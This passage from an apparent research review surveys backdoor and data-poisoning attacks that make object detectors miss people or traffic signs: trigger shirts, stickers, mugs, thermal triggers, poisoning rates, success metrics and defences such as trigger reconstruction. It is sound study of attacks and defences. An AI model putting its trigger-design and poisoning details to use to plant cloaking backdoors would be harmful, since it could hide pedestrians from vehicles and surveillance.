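The last column shows that the square rarely hid an object just by covering part of it. The attack's main weakness is its poisoning rate. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, the researchers tampered with every training image, which would require control of the whole dataset. The attack on YOLOv3 needed far fewer poisoned images. It still hid 92.6% of objects at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 43.9% at 1%.

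The toy example from earlier suggests why this attack needs so many images. In the basic attack, a detector that ignores the shirt keeps getting training examples wrong, so training pushes it to use the shirt. In this attack, a detector could ignore the noise squares and still get every example right, because the squares appear only where there is nothing to detect. Training pushes it to learn the connection only because the squares make some of the background slightly easier to recognise.

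Cheng and colleagues tested only objects that the detector found without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and high as the square. These rules make sense for isolating the backdoor's effect, but they exclude the small, distant objects that matter to a fast-moving car. The researchers also added every trigger digitally, so they didn't test whether a printed patch or a piece of clothing would work. In a 2026 re-test, Dunnett and colleagues found much lower success rates when the trigger's size varied with the object.

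An auditor who compares the labels with the objects would find nothing wrong, but might notice the five noise squares in each tampered photograph. Cheng and colleagues also tried a single square per image and half-transparent squares, and YOLOv3 still missed about 99% of the objects. But every training image in those tests was poisoned, so the results don't show that faint or sparse squares would work if only 5% of the images were poisoned.

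*Mirage* (2026) extends the idea beyond cameras to detectors that use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Its backdoor attack leaves the labels unaltered.

### What gives each attack away?

| Attack | What an auditor could notice | What the attacker must know about the victim's processing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | People without a box, all in the same shirt | Nothing specific | Someone restores the boxes or removes the images |
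| *TransCAB* | Faint traces at full size, and a person without a box after resizing | Input size and resizing method | The victim uses another input size or an extra random resize |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same pattern in the background of many images | Nothing specific | Too few images contain the trigger, or its size differs from training |

Checking the images in the form the detector receives would help against both the missing boxes and *TransCAB*, because both leave a person unlabelled. It wouldn't help against the attack by Cheng and colleagues, where the labels are correct at any image size. The auditor would instead have to notice that unrelated photographs share a pattern. At a poisoning rate of 5%, nearly 6,000 COCO images would contain the pattern, so a square of noise should be fairly easy to spot. A copyright mark, which also worked as a trigger when every training image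 contained it, would look much less out of place.

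## What makes a physical trigger fail or succeed in front of a camera?

A trigger pasted into an image reaches the detector exactly as the attacker drew it, but a sticker or printed shirt looks different depending on distance, angle and light. Attacks that worked on edited images were often much less effective when a camera filmed a physical trigger. They worked best when the camera captured the trigger clearly and the training images had shown it under varied conditions.

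### Stickers on signs and cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, put real stickers on traffic signs and car roofs and filmed them from moving vehicles. They found that the usual poisoning method, pasting digital triggers into the training images, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it had worked on image classifiers.

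Doan and colleagues released a test set of 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, nearly three times as many as the T-shirt study. They filmed the signs from 60 to 10 metres away, using a phone mounted on the dashboard of a car driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. They filmed moving cars from a drone about 20 metres above them. The triggers were a Post-it note and a flower on the signs, and two other stickers on the cars. Some videos show no trigger and serve as a baseline, which the T-shirt study lacked.

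None of these triggers hid people. In the demonstrations by Doan and colleagues, the trigger makes the detector miss stop, give-way and speed-limit signs. In their other clips, the detector labels a give-way sign as a 110 km/h speed limit and cars as motorcycles.

Doan and colleagues point out that detectors differ from classifiers in their architecture and often work in harder conditions. For example, a car travelling at 80 km/h goes from 60 to 10 metres away from a trigger sticker in just over two seconds, and the sticker's apparent width grows sixfold in that time. By a rough estimate, a typical phone camera would record a sticker the size of a Post-it note as about 4 pixels wide at 60 metres and 23 pixels wide at 10. If software then shrinks the frame to 1,280 pixels across, those widths fall to about 1 and 8 pixels.

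A detector that has seen the trigger only as a sharp, pasted square in training may well not recognise it on camera. A single object usually fills a classifier's input image, so the trigger's size varies much less, which may be why pasted triggers worked better on classifiers.

### What MORPHING changes

Doan and colleagues developed the MORPHING attack to close this gap. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it adds objects with the trigger to empty parts of the training scenes, using images of physical triggers from a separate collection. The detector therefore learns a version of the trigger that is closer to how it looks on camera.

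Doan and colleagues call MORPHING remarkably successful. They report that it also works with correct labels, and that an attacker can make the triggers in the training images invisible to people without making the real stickers less effective. Dunnett and colleagues object that it needs the extra collection of objects and assumes scenes with enough empty space. A crowded station or cafeteria may not have that space.

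Dunnett and colleagues also tested MORPHING on the filmed signs, next to the simpler method of pasting in a trigger and deleting the sign's box. The table gives the share of signs that vanished, first with pasted triggers and then with real ones:

| Detector | Deleted boxes: pasted → filmed | MORPHING: pasted → filmed |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% → 14.5% | 13.2% → 15.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% → 0.5% | 12.9% → 7.7% |
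| YOLOv5 | 65.1% → 35.5% | 54.4% → 50.7% |
| DINO | 94.4% → 70.3% | 64.3% → 54.9% |

Doan and colleagues found that deleting boxes became 24 to 45 percentage points less effective with a physical trigger on the three detectors where it had worked at all. MORPHING lost less than 10 points on every detector.

But the results for DINO show that pasted triggers can carry over, since deleting boxes still hid 70% of the filmed signs, more than MORPHING did. MORPHING also looks much weaker here than in the original study. Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to hide signs of any class and trained the detectors on a different set of sign images, so this isn't an exact replication. (Their own attack, which requires control of training, hid more of the filmed signs from all four detectors than either method.)

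Pasted triggers also carried over better to real stickers when the goal was a wrong label. In the same tests, BadDet's misclassification attack produced the attacker's chosen class on 80% to 94% of the filmed signs. Faster R-CNN also reported the correct class on 99% of those signs, so the real sticker often added a wrong box without removing the correct one. Hiding an object requires removing the correct box, which is probably why disappearance attacks lose more of their effect in front of a camera.

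### A printed face that hides people

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, tried to hide people, with a picture of a human face as the trigger. Their attacker controls the training of a YOLOv5 detector and then offers it for download. They first pasted the face onto people in COCO images and varied the poisoning rate, which they define by counting annotated boxes instead of images:

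| Poisoning rate | People hidden | Average precision for "person", images with and without the trigger combined |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 15.4 |
| 20% | 87.6% | 19.8 |
| 10% | 85.9% | 22.6 |
| 5% | 85.0% | 38.7 |
| 2% | 78.3% | 45.5 |
| 1% | 57.5% | 52.8 |
| None | not applicable | 60.5 |

The ASR hardly changes between 50% and 5%, then falls quickly. The attack looks weaker at low rates when measured by average precision, which rises from 22.6 to 38.7 between 10% and 5%, while the ASR drops by less than one point. This is likely because many of the people who vanish at the 5% rate still have a low-confidence box, which affects average precision but not the ASR. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold might therefore recover some of them.

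The size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoning rate over most of this range. When Qian and colleagues scaled the face to fit each person, it hid 86% of people at a 10% poisoning rate. Faces of a fixed size, between 20 and 120 pixels wide, hid only 31% to 50%, and the largest face did worst. A print on a shirt grows and shrinks in the image with its wearer, so a detector trained on a fixed size learns a pattern that cameras rarely record. Qian and colleagues call this the main reason that backdoors with fixed triggers do badly in the real world. The attack success rate changed little when they replaced the part of YOLOv5 that extracts image features, ranging from 84% to 87% across five networks.

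They also compared their attack with BadDet, which hid 20% of people in their tests. Chan and colleagues had reported 57% for BadDet on YOLOv3 and COCO, though with a higher poisoning rate. The comparison may therefore make the new method look better than it is, but the test of fixed sizes doesn't depend on BadDet and supports the same conclusion.

### Noise, blur and light

A second version of the backdoor dealt with other changes in the trigger's appearance. Qian and colleagues trained it on distorted triggers and chose the distortions that made the trigger hardest to recognise. Without any distortion, it was slightly less effective than the first version, hiding 81% of people instead of 83%. The extra training paid off when the trigger was harder to see:

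| Distortion | People hidden, first version | People hidden, trained on distorted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest random noise | 48% | 67% |
| Moderate motion blur | 76% | 81% |
| Heaviest motion blur | 10% | 15% |
| Heaviest rain | 69% | 76% |
| Colour saturation reduced by a fifth | 55% | 68% |
| Colour saturation reduced by four-fifths | 25% | 45% |

Rain had little effect because the drops covered only small parts of the face. Even mild changes in saturation, which stood in for changes in light, made the trigger much less effective. Heavy blur made both versions fail.

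Real blur might help the attacker more than the table suggests. The normal detector's accuracy barely changed under the heaviest blur, so the test seems to have blurred only the trigger. Blurring a whole frame also makes the person harder to find.

To vary distance and angle, Qian and colleagues built a virtual world with 3D software and put the face on the shirts of computer-generated people:

| Condition in the virtual world | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained on distorted triggers |
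|---|---|---|
| 2 metres from the camera | 92% | 100% |
| 7 metres | 17% | 83% |
| 12 metres | 13% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 100% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 21% | 75% |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 4% | 29% |

Unlike the T-shirt study, these tests changed one condition at a time. They suggest that training can largely make up for distance, at least up to 12 metres, but much less for a side view. At 60 degrees, a flat print looks half as wide as from the front, and on a person, part of it also curves out of sight.

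The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so each probably comes from only 24 images. That is enough to establish the drop from 92% to 17%, but not the difference between 83% and 79%.

### The same face on a real shirt

Qian and colleagues then had the face printed on a T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, three in a corridor and six on a rooftop. The table gives the average share of frames in which each detector missed the wearer:

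| Scene | Normal detector | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained on distorted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, sunny day | 3.0% | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Rooftop, sunny | 2.3% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| Rooftop, rain | 1.5% | 5.2% | 68.8% |

Outdoors, the detector with the ordinary backdoor missed the wearer only slightly more often than a normal detector did. The improved version clearly worked, but its success rate averaged 60% over the nine videos, far below the 80% to 90% that Qian and colleagues reached on edited images. Individual videos ranged from 36% to 78%. All of these rates are much too low for someone trying to walk past a camera without ever being detected.

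It may seem odd that the attack did best in the rain. In the virtual world, very bright light had weakened it, so the softer light of a rainy day may have helped. Distances and angles also varied between the videos, and with three videos per scene, chance is another possible explanation. (Two of the nine scores for the improved version are identical to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.)

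Folds in the cloth could explain part of the drop between edited images and video. Qian and colleagues describe folds as unavoidable on a real shirt but didn't measure their effect, which they could have done by filming the same face on a flat board. Wrinkles had a large effect on the adversarial T-shirts of Xu and colleagues, whose patterns relied on fine detail. A backdoor trigger with a simple shape and a strong colour should be affected less.

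The shop-bought bear shirt did much better, with an average ASR of about 98% against one-stage detectors. The most obvious difference is that Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on photographs of people wearing the shirt, so the images contained real folds, shadows and side views. But the two studies also differ in their detectors, videos and triggers. A printed face may be a poor trigger because most of the labelled people in COCO also have visible faces, and from a distance it could look much like a real one. The bear shirt had a distinctive colour that covered the whole torso.

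### A mug from every side

A trigger that someone carries can appear anywhere in the image and face any direction. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the detector DETR.

One backdoor made the detector label every object in the image as a person. During training, the trigger was always in the top-left corner. Across 144 trigger positions in the test images, the attack worked only about 4% of the time on average. In a similar test, training with the trigger in two positions instead of one raised the average from 6% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions.

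The trigger's size also had a strong effect. A backdoor trained with a trigger 50 pixels wide worked 87% of the time at that size. The rate fell to about 70% when the trigger was 100 pixels wide, and to less than 10% when it was 10 pixels wide.

For their main attack, Liu and colleagues used photographs of a mug from many sides and varied its size and position during training. Two versions of the attack made things disappear. One hid every person in the image and the other hid every object. The table compares them with a simple backdoor that had the trigger in one corner throughout training:

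| What vanishes | Training | Success with the trigger in the corner | Average success over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person | One corner | 99.6% | 9.7% |
| Every person | Varied size, position and view | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Every object | One corner | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| Every object | Varied size, position and view | 97.7% | 90.6% |

The two kinds of training would have looked equally good in a test with the trigger in the usual corner. The varied training also did little harm to ordinary accuracy. The detector that hid people had an mAP of 71.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 72.2 for a clean detector.

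All these tests used mugs pasted into COCO images, so they don't show that a real mug would hide anyone from a camera. The researchers picked a view of the mug at random for each position, apparently from the same photographs they had used in training. The high success rates are therefore better evidence for familiar views than for new ones, and they don't separate the effects of rotation and position. The attack also requires control of training and, for disappearance, a poisoning rate of 70%.

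The mug also differs from the trigger T-shirt in that it makes the detector miss everyone in the picture, including people with no connection to the mug.

Position is probably less of a problem for clothing. The shirt is always on the person it should hide, and because wearers move around, an attacker who photographs them gets many positions and sizes without planning them.

### Cones, basketballs and warm objects

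*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* describes one of the few tests of ordinary objects as triggers on a real road. The researchers used traffic cones to attack a model that detects lanes, not people. In 100 images taken on closed roads by day and by night, the attack worked 57% of the time. This rate was lower than in simulation, which the researchers had expected because they had not retrained the model on real scenes. Artificial rain, blur and obstruction lowered it to between 45% and 49%.

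*Detector Collapse* (2024) also uses natural objects, such as a basketball, as triggers. One of its two attacks floods the output with false detections, and the other makes objects invisible. Both aim to disable the detector for objects in general rather than hide one chosen person. The reported gains over earlier attacks are between 10 and 60 percentage points. However, an operator would quickly notice such a failure.

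Thermal cameras record heat, so a printed bear at the same temperature as the surrounding cloth would barely show up. In *Physical Backdoor* (2024), Yin, Lou and colleagues found that temperature mattered most for triggers aimed at thermal detectors, along with size, material and how well the trigger was concealed. Their highest reported success rates were 98.2% on benchmark images and 98.4% with a thermal camera at an intersection and in a car park, but these figures don't separate people from vehicles. A warm or cold trigger also drifts towards the temperature of its surroundings, so unlike a printed shirt, it may stop working within minutes or hours.

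### Relations between objects as triggers

Two recent attacks use the relation between objects as the trigger. Zhao and colleagues, whose *CIS-BA* hid people from YOLOv8 at up to 17 metres, criticise single-object triggers because the attacker has to anticipate every state in which the object might appear. A relation between two objects may survive changes that would spoil a printed pattern. For example, one object is still next to another when the light is dim or the cloth creases.

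*Phantom* (2026) combines this idea with an attack on non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. A backdoor that produces a confident but wrong box could cause the detector to discard the right one. The attack can make the detector misclassify, misplace, invent or miss objects, and the paper reports that it also works in physical environments. These results concern objects in general. If the attack depends on non-maximum suppression, it should work less well on detectors that skip this step, such as YOLO26.

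A spatial relation between objects could be harder to keep exclusive to the attacker than a rare print. Everyday scenes are full of objects next to, above or in front of each other, so bystanders might activate the backdoor by accident. The attacker would need cover samples to prevent this, just as with shirts of similar colours.

### Distance, variety and light

A print on a shirt is always smaller than the person wearing it, which limits how far away any cloaking trigger can work. The width of a 30-centimetre print is about 18% of the height of a 1.7-metre person, so when that person is 60 pixels tall in the image, the print is only about 11 pixels wide. A detector can often still find a person of that size, but the fixed trigger in the tests by Liu and colleagues had lost nearly all its effect when it was about 11 pixels wide. There should therefore be a range of distances at which the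 detector recognises the person but not the trigger. Better training or a larger trigger can narrow this range. The strong colour of the bear shirt may be why it still worked at 10 metres.

The evidence that varied training images help is strong, because studies with different detectors and triggers agree. Ma and colleagues made the T-shirt attack on YOLOv3 clearly more reliable by adding 50 photographs. Scaling the face to its wearer and moving the mug around the image had even larger effects, though only in edited images.

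Not every kind of variety helps. Qian and colleagues tried methods from image classification that each vary only the distance, rotation, brightness or noise, and these hid just 17% to 24% of people at a 10% poisoning rate. They argue that a single kind of change covers too little of the variation in the real world. Photographs of the real trigger contain many such changes at once, and the T-shirt study is the best evidence that a few hundred photographs can be enough. No study has measured how much the photographs contribute by training the same detector once with photographs and once with pasted copies of the same shirt.

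There is less evidence on camera conditions. A flat printed trigger clearly works less well when seen from the side, and rain seems to matter little unless it hides the trigger. The effect of light is harder to judge, because Qian and colleagues varied it mainly in software, and Ma and colleagues changed the light and the location together.

Doan and colleagues filmed from moving cars at up to 60 metres, but their triggers were on signs. Ma and colleagues hid people, as did Qian and colleagues, but both teams filmed with phones in places such as corridors, car parks and rooftops. We can therefore only guess from these results whether a shirt could hide a pedestrian from an approaching car.

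## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Ma and colleagues used poisoned data alone to hide people from three one-stage detectors in about 98% of video frames. When Dunnett and colleagues tried deleting boxes too, only 35% of objects vanished from FCOS, also a one-stage detector. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. But researchers also measure success in different ways, and some measures can make an attack look much stronger or weaker than it is.

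### How mAP can mislead

Luo and colleagues judged their attack by how far mAP fell when objects carried the trigger. That drop doesn't prove that the objects disappeared, because mAP also falls when a detector finds every object but draws extra or badly placed boxes.

Suppose ten people in a set of test images all carry the trigger, and "person" is the only class. Each person can match only one predicted box, so any other box counts as a false detection. Suppose also that the false boxes are more confident than the correct ones. Four imaginary detectors would then score as follows:

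| What the detector draws | Average precision | People missed at an IoU of 0.5 | People with no box on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct box on 5 people, nothing on the other 5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| A correct box on all 10, plus one false box beside each | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A correct box on all 10, plus three false boxes beside each | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| One box on each person, shifted sideways by half its width | 0% | 10 | 0 |

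The detector that misses five of the ten people makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, where its precision-recall curve stops. The detector that draws a false box beside each person finds all ten people, but the ten false boxes rank above the ten correct ones, so its precision never exceeds 10/20, or 50%. Both get an average precision of 50%, although the trigger hid five people from the first detector and none from the second.

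Dunnett and colleagues found this problem in the attack by Luo and colleagues, which sets the width and height of annotated boxes to zero. The backdoored detectors often drew duplicate boxes on an object or phantom boxes near it, probably because of the zero-size boxes in the training data. The table compares mAP on images with the trigger with the share of objects that the detector missed. It also gives the results for a stronger attack that Dunnett and colleagues developed themselves, which requires control of training:

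| Detector | Zero-size boxes: mAP | Zero-size boxes: objects hidden | Stronger attack: mAP | Stronger attack: objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44.4% | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 28.7% | 0.3 | 97.0% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 97.9% | 0.9 | 97.6% |

Faster R-CNN still found more than half of the objects and FCOS found 71%, even though the zero-size boxes looked almost completely successful against all three detectors when judged by mAP. Extra boxes may not explain the whole gap, because the two measures seem to come from different test images. Every object had the trigger in the original mAP test, whereas Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object at a time when they counted hidden objects.

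When an attack targets only people, mAP understates its effect. Chan and colleagues noted that losing one class hardly affects an average over many. COCO has 80 classes, so even if average precision for "person" fell from 75 to zero, mAP would drop by less than one point. Zeng and colleagues hid 99.9% of people from YOLOv5 on COCO, while mAP fell only from 54.0 to 52.4.

Researchers still use mAP to decide whether a backdoor works. For a 2026 study of backdoor detection, Wang and colleagues trained a pool of detectors and kept backdoored ones only if their mAP was above 60% on clean images and below 5% on images with the trigger. That rule makes sense for attacks meant to disrupt a whole image, but it could admit a "disappearance" model that mostly produces false detections, and it would reject one that hides only people.

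### When a high ASR means little

The share of hidden objects is a more direct measure, but it needs to be compared with the share of objects missed without the trigger. If a detector misses 95% of people with the trigger and 90% of people without it, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%, but the trigger adds only 5 percentage points.

In prompt-tuning experiments, Raj and Arora tested three ways of planting a disappearance backdoor on six datasets, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in 17 of the 18 combinations. Only nine combinations passed a stricter test, which required the trigger to cut average precision for the target class by at least half and the tuned detector to beat the untuned one on clean images. The version that tuned only the text side failed this test on all six datasets, despite an ASR of 100% on each. On a dataset of mushrooms, its average precision rose from 62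 to 79 when the trigger was present.

This problem doesn't seriously affect the T-shirt results. The detectors still found the other people in the videos, and their average precision for "person" on ordinary photographs was normal.

The T-shirt study's definition of success is more of a concern because it counts every frame with an IoU below 0.5, even if the detector drew a badly placed box on the wearer and a car could still brake. This is plausible with a shirt, because a detector that has learned to ignore the torso might still draw a box around the wearer's head or legs.

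The study doesn't report how many of the frames counted as successes had a misplaced box. I expect few did, since Ma and colleagues describe the box as vanishing and released their videos for others to check. Misclassification attacks also provide some indirect evidence. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, their results barely changed, which suggests the boxes on objects with the trigger were mostly well placed. But they didn't try thresholds below 0.5, at which a misplaced box could count as a detection. Recounting the T-shirt frames with a threshold of 0.1 would show how many had a misplaced box.

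ASR can also mislead when the goal is a wrong label. In the re-test of BadDet's misclassification attack on COCO, all three detectors gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the objects, but they also kept a box with the correct label on 45% to 76% of the objects. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report how often the correct label remains. With their own attack, it remained on at most 3% of the objects.

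### Counting objects one at a time

To compare disappearance attacks fairly, Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object, checked whether the detector still found that object at an IoU of 0.5, and repeated this for each suitable object in the test images. Their test covers many more separate scenes than the 18 attack videos in the T-shirt study, though all the triggers in its COCO images were digital.

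The trigger was a blue square in the middle of the object. Its width was a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. The researchers left out objects whose shorter side was under 40 pixels, because the square would have been smaller than 4 pixels. The results are therefore weak evidence about distant pedestrians.

They tested attacks that only change the training data, along with their own, which also changes how the detector learns. Their method adds a penalty during training whenever the detector still confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger. All the attacks aimed to hide objects of any class. The table gives the share of COCO objects hidden, with mAP on clean images in brackets:

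| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (39.2) | (37.0) | (50.4) |
| Deleted boxes | 35.1% (37.3) | 39.7% (36.6) | 97.4% (38.0) |
| Zero-size boxes | 28.7% (37.6) | 44.4% (20.4) | 97.9% (41.6) |
| Correct labels, trigger in the background | 33.4% (35.3) | 38.2% (35.7) | 32.2% (44.1) |
| The same, with triggers of random size | 55.2% (35.5) | 61.9% (35.1) | 79.9% (38.5) |
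| Added training penalty | 97.0% (38.0) | 98.5% (36.1) | 97.6% (44.4) |

Deleting boxes worked very well on DINO, but accuracy on clean images fell by 12 points. A victim who knew what DINO normally scores would probably notice. The penalty method lowered clean accuracy by six points on DINO and by only about one on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

The table has no row showing how many objects a clean detector would miss anyway, so some of the 35% for FCOS may be ordinary misses. If so, deleting boxes was even less effective than it looks.

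Zero-size boxes also badly damaged Faster R-CNN's accuracy in this test, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported a loss of only half a point. The re-test may have used more poison. Dunnett and colleagues cite 25% as the original poisoning rate, but Luo and colleagues had tampered with 5% of the images. (They may be counting objects instead of images, since their definition of the rate varies from one attack to another.)

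### Changing the size and position of the trigger

Cheng and colleagues, who left the labels correct and put triggers in the background, had used a trigger of one fixed size for both training and testing. The re-test shows how much this helped them:

| Detector | Trained on one size: same size → scaled to the object | Trained on random sizes: same size → scaled to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% → 38.2% | 61.6% → 61.9% |
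| FCOS | 56.0% → 33.4% | 53.1% → 55.2% |
| DINO | 50.7% → 32.2% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

Training with random trigger sizes fixed the problem, so fixed-size training had caused it. Scaling the trigger to the person also made a large difference in the face-on-a-shirt experiments.

To test position, Dunnett and colleagues switched to traffic signs. They trained some detectors with the trigger at a fixed height on the sign and others with it at random places, then tested each in the same way as it was trained. They also tested their penalty method on the filmed signs from Doan and colleagues, which carry real stickers:

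| Detector | Deleted boxes: fixed → random position | Training penalty: fixed → random position | Training penalty, fixed position, filmed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% → 27.5% | 93.8% → 83.7% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% → 3.9% | 94.9% → 89.4% | 62.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% → 17.3% | 93.0% → 87.1% | 65.6% |
| DINO | 94.4% → 87.2% | 97.8% → 92.3% | 85.2% |

The drop with deleted boxes occurred even though these detectors had seen the trigger in many positions during training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a trigger that was always in one corner during training failed elsewhere in the image, but in this case varying the position seems to have made the backdoor itself harder to learn, at least for YOLOv5 and FCOS.

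Even when the attacker controlled training, the attack worked less well with real stickers than with edited images. The penalty method's success rate fell by 13 to 34 percentage points on the filmed signs, so its rate of 97% or more on COCO is not a good guide to how well it would work on camera.

The blue square may have been a weak choice of trigger. Dunnett and colleagues needed it to match the filmed signs, but green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares all worked better with their own attack. On FCOS, for example, the green square hid 96% of signs and the blue one 84%. They didn't repeat this test for the attack that deletes boxes, which might also have worked better with another colour.

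### Would more poisoned images help?

Dunnett and colleagues tested whether the simpler attacks only needed more tampered images. They raised the poisoning rate on the traffic signs as far as 100%. With deleted or zero-size boxes, more signs disappeared, but accuracy on clean images fell. Results against FCOS improved at rates above 25% but never came close to those of the penalty method. Results for the attack by Doan and colleagues, which adds extra objects to the scene, hardly changed.

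The penalty method became steadily more effective as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 30%, and it worked best between 30% and 75%. These are very high rates, but an attacker who runs the training doesn't have to show anyone the images.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a disappearance backdoor. Their results support this for attacks on objects of any class, since the same method's success varied widely between detectors. In an appendix, they go further and conclude that such attacks need changes to the training process to be effective. That is too strong, because deleting boxes hid 94% of signs from DINO and lowered its mAP only from 59.3 to 56.3.

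### Why do other studies find that poisoning works?

Zeng and colleagues published new results for poisoned data in September 2026, eight months after *BadDet+*. They used BadDet's method with a chessboard trigger, tampered with 10% to 30% of the images and tried to hide only people:

| Detector | People hidden, VOC | People hidden, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.3% | 81.7% |

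The Faster R-CNN figures are within two points of those Chan and colleagues reported in 2022, so a fluke is unlikely. A Poké Ball sticker pasted into the images hid 99% of people from YOLOv5 on both datasets. It was a little less effective than the chessboard on Faster R-CNN, hiding 58% of people on VOC and 76% on COCO.

On COCO, poisoned data hid 82% of people from Faster R-CNN in one study and 40% of objects from it in another, so the type of detector can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the attacks had different goals. "Person" is the most common class in COCO, so an attacker who targets only people can supply many examples of the one exception the detector has to learn. An attacker who wants to hide any object has to teach the detector to ignore objects of 80 different classes when they carry the same small square.

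Zeng and colleagues also used a different trigger, a chessboard 15 or 29 pixels wide, whereas the blue squares could be as small as 4 pixels. In BadDet's test, every person in the image had a trigger, which may give the detector a stronger signal than one square on one object.

The T-shirt study is further still from the re-test:

| | T-shirt study | Re-test of deleted boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What should vanish | People | Objects of any class |
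| Trigger | A blue shirt with a bear | A small blue square |
| Trigger in the training images | Photographed on real people | Pasted in digitally |
| Detectors | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet, Faster R-CNN | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5 |
| What the researchers counted | Video frames | Single objects |

The trigger's size alone could matter a great deal. On a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the blue square would be 10 pixels wide and cover 0.5% of the box. A shirt might cover a quarter of the box, about 50 times as much. Because the shirt's colour fills a large area, the detector can recognise the trigger even when details are blurred.

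The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Ma and colleagues hid people from Faster R-CNN in 14% of frames with poisoned data alone, and in 94% with control of training. For Dunnett and colleagues, the rate rose from 40% to 98% for COCO objects and from 4% to 95% for signs. The studies disagree about one-stage detectors, but they tested different ones, so neither refutes the other.

### One-stage and two-stage detectors again

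On COCO, deleting boxes worked slightly less well against FCOS, a one-stage detector, than against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, but on traffic signs it worked far better against FCOS. The COCO result conflicts with the view that one-stage detectors are easy to attack and two-stage detectors are resistant.

Dunnett and colleagues prefer to group detectors by how many predictions each object can match during training, which puts DINO with YOLO and FCOS with Faster R-CNN. This grouping fits the COCO results well but the sign results less well, because deleting boxes hid fewer signs from YOLOv5 (17%) than from FCOS (28%) once the trigger's position varied.

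The loss function doesn't fully explain the differences between detectors either, since DINO and FCOS both use focal loss but were at opposite ends of the COCO results.

Training FCOS on the public T-shirt images could show how much of its resistance is real. If the bear shirt hid its wearer from FCOS as reliably as it did from CenterNet, the low figure on COCO would mostly be due to the tiny trigger and the attempt to hide every class. If FCOS still detected the wearer, that would be much stronger evidence that some one-stage detectors resist poisoned data.

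## How can a defender detect or remove such a backdoor?

Several published defences catch or weaken backdoors that hide objects from detectors, but researchers have tested them mostly on small patterns pasted into images. A T-shirt used as a trigger is a harder case because it bends, turns and fills much of its wearer's bounding box. A defender who has only the finished model can scan or retrain it, while a camera's operator can check frames as they arrive.

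### Why a good test score proves little

Ma and colleagues conclude that a validation set can't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary test images almost never contain the trigger. Even if one did, the effect would be hard to notice. If the test images show 5,000 people and one wears the trigger shirt, missing that person lowers recall for "person" by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the usual difference between two training runs.

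Testing particular clothes would be more useful. A company worried about a backdoor triggered by its uniform could film its staff in uniform and count the frames in which the detector misses them. This takes minutes and works however the attacker planted the backdoor. But it only covers the garments the tester thinks of, and the attacker can choose any garment on sale.

### Why defences for image classifiers fall short

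Many backdoor defences for classifiers rely on the trigger dominating the output. STRIP, for example, changes the image repeatedly and checks whether the predicted label stays suspiciously stable. This check is always possible with a classifier, which gives each image one label. A detector instead outputs many boxes, and a cloaking attack leaves the hidden person without one, so there is no label for that person to check.

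In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted four classifier defences, including STRIP, to object detectors. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a defence rates a random image with the trigger as more suspicious than a random clean image. Guessing gives 0.5. On a YOLOv5 model with a backdoor that hid people in COCO images, the four defences scored between 0.46 and 0.59.

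Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, a defence for object detectors, in BadDet. It blends pieces of clean objects into each predicted box and measures how uncertain the class becomes. It reached 0.69. Like STRIP, it examines existing predictions, so it has little to examine when the attack removes one.

Defences that clean the image can damage it too much for a detector to work well. Zeng and colleagues applied ZIP, a classifier defence, to a detector with a misclassification backdoor. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 2.8%, but mAP was 30.6, compared with 52.8 for clean images without the defence. A classifier may still recognise a dog in a blurred image, but a detector also has to find the edges of every object.

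### Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger reconstruction looks for a pattern that switches on a hidden behaviour. The defender starts with clean images of people, pastes in a trial pattern t, and uses an optimiser to change it until the people disappear. In simplified form, the search minimises

average confidence in "person" with t in the image + λ × size of t

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If a tiny pattern hides nearly everyone, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger, but does need the model's weights to guide the search.

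Detecting or removing a backdoor is harder in object detectors than in classifiers because the trigger could be anywhere in the image and could affect any of thousands of candidate boxes. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving more weight to the boxes that the trigger affects most. Shen and colleagues tested the method on 168 models, covering three datasets, three detector architectures and two kinds of attack. It was up to 38% more accurate than six earlier methods and had a tenth of the overhead.

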